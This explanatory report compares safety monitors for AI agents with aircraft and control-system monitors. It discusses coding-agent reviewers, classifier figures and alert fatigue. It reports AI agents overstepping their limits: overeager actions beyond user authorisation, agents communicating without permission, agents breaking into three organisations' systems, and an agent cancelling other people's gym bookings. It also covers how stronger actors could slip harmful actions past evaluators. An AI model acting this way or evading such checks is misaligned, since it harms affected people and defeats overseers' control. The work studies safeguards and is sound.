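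Christiano asked how the planner would acquire this ability, and why the supervisor would not acquire it the same way. Alfour suggested that the planner would learn by acting, for example by trying ten techniques it found online and discovering that the tenth works. Christiano replied that in his arrangement the supervisor sees the same experiments. The two would be parts of one model, trained on the same episodes, with one part rewarded for good plans and the other for accurate answers about what plans will do. If planning years ahead requires a better understanding of the world, both parts can use that understanding.

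Christiano did not claim that the supervisor would automatically use the planner's knowledge. His own research concerned cases in which the planner implicitly understands something about a plan's consequences but the supervisor doesn't use that knowledge when it answers. Alfour still worried that the planner would become entangled with tools, other programs and successors that it had built, until the supervisor was judging only a small part of the system. Christiano thought this only moved the difficulty elsewhere, since supervisors can judge a plan to build a successor like any other plan. That seems right if there is an identifiable plan to judge, but a system that grows through many small additions made for convenience may never submit one.

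Christiano's answer depends on the supervisor sharing the planner's data and internal knowledge, and a separate harm evaluator deliberately gives up much of that. LawZero wants to train its predictor separately, partly so that it won't inherit an actor's goals. The more separate the evaluator is, the less reason we have to expect it to learn what the actor learns. An evaluator built from the actor's own model would already have what the actor has learned, but it would also tend to miss the same things.

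Zhao and colleagues have a little evidence on this trade-off. The guardrail raised rule-following by 8.3 points when Qwen3.5-27B was both actor and evaluator, compared with 2.7 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash was the evaluator and 3.7 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was. If shared blind spots were the main problem, one would expect a different model to help more as the evaluator. But the actor's scores without any guardrail varied by two points between these comparisons, so the differences could be partly noise and are weak grounds for choosing an evaluator.

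A critic of Bengio's proposal worries that an evaluator less intelligent than the agent it guards could be fooled about the purpose of the agent's actions. In the SafePred experiments, weak evaluators mostly erred by being too cautious. Chen and colleagues found that smaller open models without extra training often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk. The actor in these experiments was not trying to fool the evaluator. With such an actor, frequent false alarms may be only a nuisance, but designers may respond by raising the evaluator's threshold, which would make it easier for a stronger actor to get harmful actions past it.

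Testers can measure the gap directly by collecting harmful patches from increasingly capable actors, labeling them by running them on a copy of the database, and checking whether the evaluator's miss rate rises with the actor's ability. If it rises steeply between last year's actor and this year's, the company has some warning about the next one. The labels will be least reliable for the newest actor, because its cleverest patches may do their damage after the copy has been switched off.

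## Monitors in use, from aircraft to AI agents

For decades, engineers have used separate monitors to guard controllers that they could not fully verify. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller performs better, but nobody can prove it safe. Engineers can prove that the simple one will keep the system safe if it takes over while the system is within a known range of conditions. A monitor lets the complex controller run within that range and switches to the simple one before the system can leave it.

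Suppose a learned controller is driving a test car towards a wall, and the simple controller can only brake. A car moving at speed v and braking at a rate b stops in a distance of v²/2b. At 20 metres per second, with b at 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to start braking when the wall is 27 metres away.

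The monitor only has to check whether the brakes would still stop the car in time. It does not have to predict what the learned controller will do next or determine why the car is heading for the wall. Search pressure does little to defeat such a monitor, because every route to the wall crosses the point where braking starts.

Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. He recommended flying under the sophisticated controller, but only in conditions from which the secondary one could recover.

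### An aircraft that pulls itself up

In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and repeatedly simulates one escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard. When the simulated path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

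Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system starts its avoidance manoeuvre at almost the last moment when it would still work, and the pilot can override it.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the resulting dive. By 2019 the system had been credited with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and the count has grown since. If it failed to act, the aircraft would crash and nobody could overlook that, so engineers can count the system's failures as well as its successes.

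### Shields for learning agents

A shield does a similar job for an agent that learns by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built shields from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They work out in advance which actions leave the agent able to obey the rule whatever the environment does next. The shield blocks or replaces all other actions, during and after training.

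One example is a water tank that must never overflow or run dry, with an inlet valve that must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and gains at most 2 litres a second. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above 94 litres. The agent can then try any plan without causing an overflow, provided the shield's model of the tank is right. If a new pump delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the total to 103.

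### Which conditions carry over

In all these systems the harm is crisp, meaning that a measurement settles whether it has happened. Only some of the harms at the company are crisp. A script can check whether a table has a working backup, but not whether somebody will need a record in fourteen months.

The monitors are also much simpler than the controllers they guard, so engineers can test or prove nearly everything about them. A general harm evaluator would lack this advantage, since Bengio and colleagues want it to be at least as capable as the actor. Confidence in it has to come from how it was trained and how it performs in tests.

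The last condition is a known safe fallback, such as braking, pulling up or closing a valve. A general agent has no single action that is safe in every situation. If the guardrail stops the database agent halfway through a move to a new server, customers' records may be split between the old and new databases, and neither will work properly.

The company can still borrow Sha's approach by asking whether it could undo a step instead of whether the step will do harm. If every deletion first copies the records to an archive that the actor cannot change, nobody has to foresee the billing dispute, because the company can retrieve the bill when the customer complains. An archive doesn't help with leaks, because the company cannot recall data once strangers have it. The company also can't archive records that privacy law requires it to erase.

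### A second model reviews the coding agent

Coding agents already combine simple rules with a harm evaluator. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a separate language model decides instead of the user. The agent can read files without review. It can also edit files in the project folder without review, because version control lets people inspect and reverse the edits. The reviewing model checks the remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run.

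The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block if in doubt. If that first answer is to block, the reviewer rereads the same material and reasons at length before deciding.

Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions by its own staff, invented attempts to leak data, and real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what its user had authorised.

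| | Safe actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Because the sample includes only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

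In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The agent then overwrites the project's shared history, and the reviewer treats the user's request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that was worth its side effects.

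This fairly directly supports the relocation objection. The reviewer could usually tell what a command would do, and its remaining difficulty was working out what the user wanted. A version that received only the commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that people had plainly asked for.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. Codex works in a sandbox, an area with restricted access to files and the network, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a typical pattern within OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay in the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. After four of these denials the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops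 and asks the user.

The Codex reviewer blocked 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour. It did about equally well in a broader test of attacks that included destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues note that it allowed most of the missed actions because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed with that judgment. A "miss" may therefore be a disagreement about the description of harm rather than a bad forecast.

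### What the figures leave out

The company can't tell much from seven denials about how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. If all seven denials were correct, it would see the same number whether the reviewer caught 90% of harmful actions in real use and let through about one, or caught only 10% and let through 63.

Developers try to settle this with invented cases, but they can only invent harms they have already thought of. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor of internal coding agents misses in open-ended real work. The miss rate also depends heavily on how testers choose the cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment with deliberately ambiguous permissions in which Claude Code's reviewer missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that reached it. The simple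 rules let others through without review, so 81% of all the unauthorised actions went ahead.

The false alarm rate is uncertain too. Trębacz and colleagues measured it on actions that users had approved, and the reviewer agreed with the users 99.1% of the time. But the researchers also warn that users approve commands without understanding them, so some of the 0.9% counted as false alarms may be dangers that the users overlooked.

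Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares real sessions with and without the reviewer. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those with the reviewer. But the comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, so any harm the system missed is absent from both figures. Users also chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, the comparison makes the reviewer look better than it is.

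None of these measurements could include harm that comes to light much later, such as when a customer disputes a bill after fourteen months, whereas an F-16 crash appears in the statistics the same day.

### Cost and delay

Companies also screen what people ask a model and what it answers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples generated from a written "constitution" that lists what is and isn't allowed. This puts the definition of harm in a document that people can edit, much as LawZero intends with H. *Exstill* (2026) summarises the published results. The first version cut the success rate of synthetic attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to answer by 23.7%.

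The next version refused fewer harmless requests and needed much less computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% in ordinary use. That would mean about 500 refusals per million harmless requests, whereas the earlier version added about 3,800. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the additional computing at about 1%. Most of the reduction in computing comes from screening every exchange with a small probe that uses the model's internal activity. A more powerful classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it cannot correct anything the probe misses.

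Experts can also get far more false alarms than the average rate suggests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry questions but 26% of expert-level ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. This supports LawZero's view that an evaluator has to be capable, but it makes Sha's goal of a simple monitor harder to achieve.

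A slow check may come too late. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its more thorough safety model in parallel with the service, so that users don't have to wait. That may be fine for deciding whether to suspend an account, but if the same arrangement guarded the database, the result could arrive after the records were gone.

### What developers changed after failures

Anthropic and Apollo Research spent two weeks looking for dangerous actions that Anthropic's reviewer approved. Apollo shared some of them and withheld others for a second test. The main fix was to give the reviewer more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

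On the cases Apollo had kept back, the improved reviewer caught about half of what it had missed before, and missed about 2% of what it had caught. Across all the cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that developers can improve an evaluator separately from the actor, and that the improvement can carry over to cases they have not seen. It is weaker evidence for retraining, because most of the gain came from giving the reviewer facts it had lacked. For our company, the equivalent facts would be a current list of every program that reads the old table.

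OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and given limited internal use. The model failed in ways earlier tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI had to fix both the model and its oversight before restoring limited access. It improved the model's alignment, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The failures appeared in real use, as critics of laboratory tests would expect, but people noticed them early enough to pause access.

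### Why people turn monitors off

When harm is rare, most alarms are false, even with a good evaluator. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the guardrail catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones. In a million actions, it will block 83 harmful ones and about 4,000 safe ones. Users who override every alarm will be right 98% of the time, so they will learn to keep doing it. Doctors respond to prescription software warnings in much the same way. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

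Developers therefore have a reason to accept more misses. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an OpenAI model that comments on proposed code changes. They deliberately let it miss some problems in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a system that is slow or noisy. A comment is worth making, in their account, if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

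is positive. Suppose a real problem would cost the company 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The comment is then worth making if its probability of being correct is above 27%. Now suppose the problem would also cost a customer the equivalent of 2,000 minutes. If the company counts this loss, the threshold falls to about 1%.

The formula doesn't specify whose losses to count. Engineers notice every false alarm, while the former customer with the disputed bill has no say in the threshold. A company can therefore raise the threshold well above the level best for everyone affected, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

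In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second before braking when it detected a sudden hazard, because the company was concerned about false alarms.

Users of coding agents loosen the rules as well. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Most of these rules cover tools such as Python, which can run almost any program, so they allow nearly as much as having no check. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff doing the same with Codex.

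People who keep permission requests on often stop reading them. Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Presumably they were less careful with an unfamiliar practice project than an engineer would be with the company's own database. Even so, an imperfect evaluator compares much better with a tired person than with the careful reviewer companies tend to imagine.

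By the same figures, these testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their refusals had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have been expected to refuse about 16 of those commands.

The design of the override affects how much protection remains. According to OpenAI, a Codex user can approve one denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. This is far safer than a rule that permits every Python command from then on. But business customers can replace part of the reviewer's policy, so the people who want the work finished may help decide what counts as harm.

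An alarm is also useless if nobody understands it. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe how an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 that agents in separate tests were communicating without permission. The team did not recognise the wider risk, and the full investigation began only after security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July.

Companies sometimes put safety ahead of commercial pressure. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging its Claude Code subscribers for the reviewer's extra computing, which removed one reason to avoid using the reviewer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost". The newsletter thezvi quotes a report that OpenAI paused Astra's training for two weeks over misalignment and kept a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. These decisions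 came after serious incidents, so they may not show what companies will do after a few years without one.

One remedy is to stop flagged processes by default. OpenAI now halts an internal process that its monitors have flagged unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Staff who ignore the alarm therefore lose their work. An agent could still do serious damage within those 30 minutes, such as deleting a database.

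### Where LawZero's system stands

Scientist AI has no comparable record, because LawZero is still building it. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page presented its theoretical work and experiments on existing language models, but gave no miss or false alarm rates for a working Scientist AI guardrail. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

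LawZero will receive C$300 million from Canada and Germany for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). LawZero describes the commitment as "up to" that amount. LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA to train and evaluate the main components at scale. In July, LawZero had about 40 staff and, The Logic reported, had not decided what its eventual product would be.

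The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex are ordinary language models, so their results cannot show whether consequence-invariant training makes an evaluator more honest. To test that, LawZero would have to compare its predictor with an ordinary model on the same proposed actions, with the same information and the same rate of false alarms.

### A predictor among other controls

Lu and Bengio would combine a predictor with restricted permissions, conventional software checks, independent verifiers, monitoring and people who can take over, rather than rely on the predictor alone. In their example, an agent proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix a security flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, while other checks establish whether the agent has permission and is working on the right system. The surrounding software can then run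 the patch, request a revised plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

In one reported incident, an Australian man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and it tested this by removing the person at the front. The man told it to undo the cancellation, but it could not. An ordinary access control that let customers cancel only their own reservations would have prevented this without any forecast of harm.

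Ordinary controls can also catch mistakes that the actor and evaluator share. In another case, Anthropic's agents were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left the machines connected. The agents broke into the systems of three real organisations. An evaluator given the same false description might have judged those actions harmless. An attempt to reach an outside website would have exposed the error.

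Lu and Bengio also suggest a silent monitor, which receives through a one-way channel a copy of everything the agent does. The agent cannot alter the monitor's records and should find it harder to tell when it is being watched. The monitor cannot block anything itself, so a person or another system must act on its reports.

Each added layer also brings more false alarms. Five checks that each wrongly block 0.4% of safe actions could together block up to 2%, which would put the operators back under pressure to loosen a check. Layers also make it harder to tell which one is failing. If the company stops losing records, the new archive may be the reason, and the evaluator may still be missing every dangerous patch. Engineers can find out by running every layer on every patch and recording the result, even when another layer has already stopped the patch.
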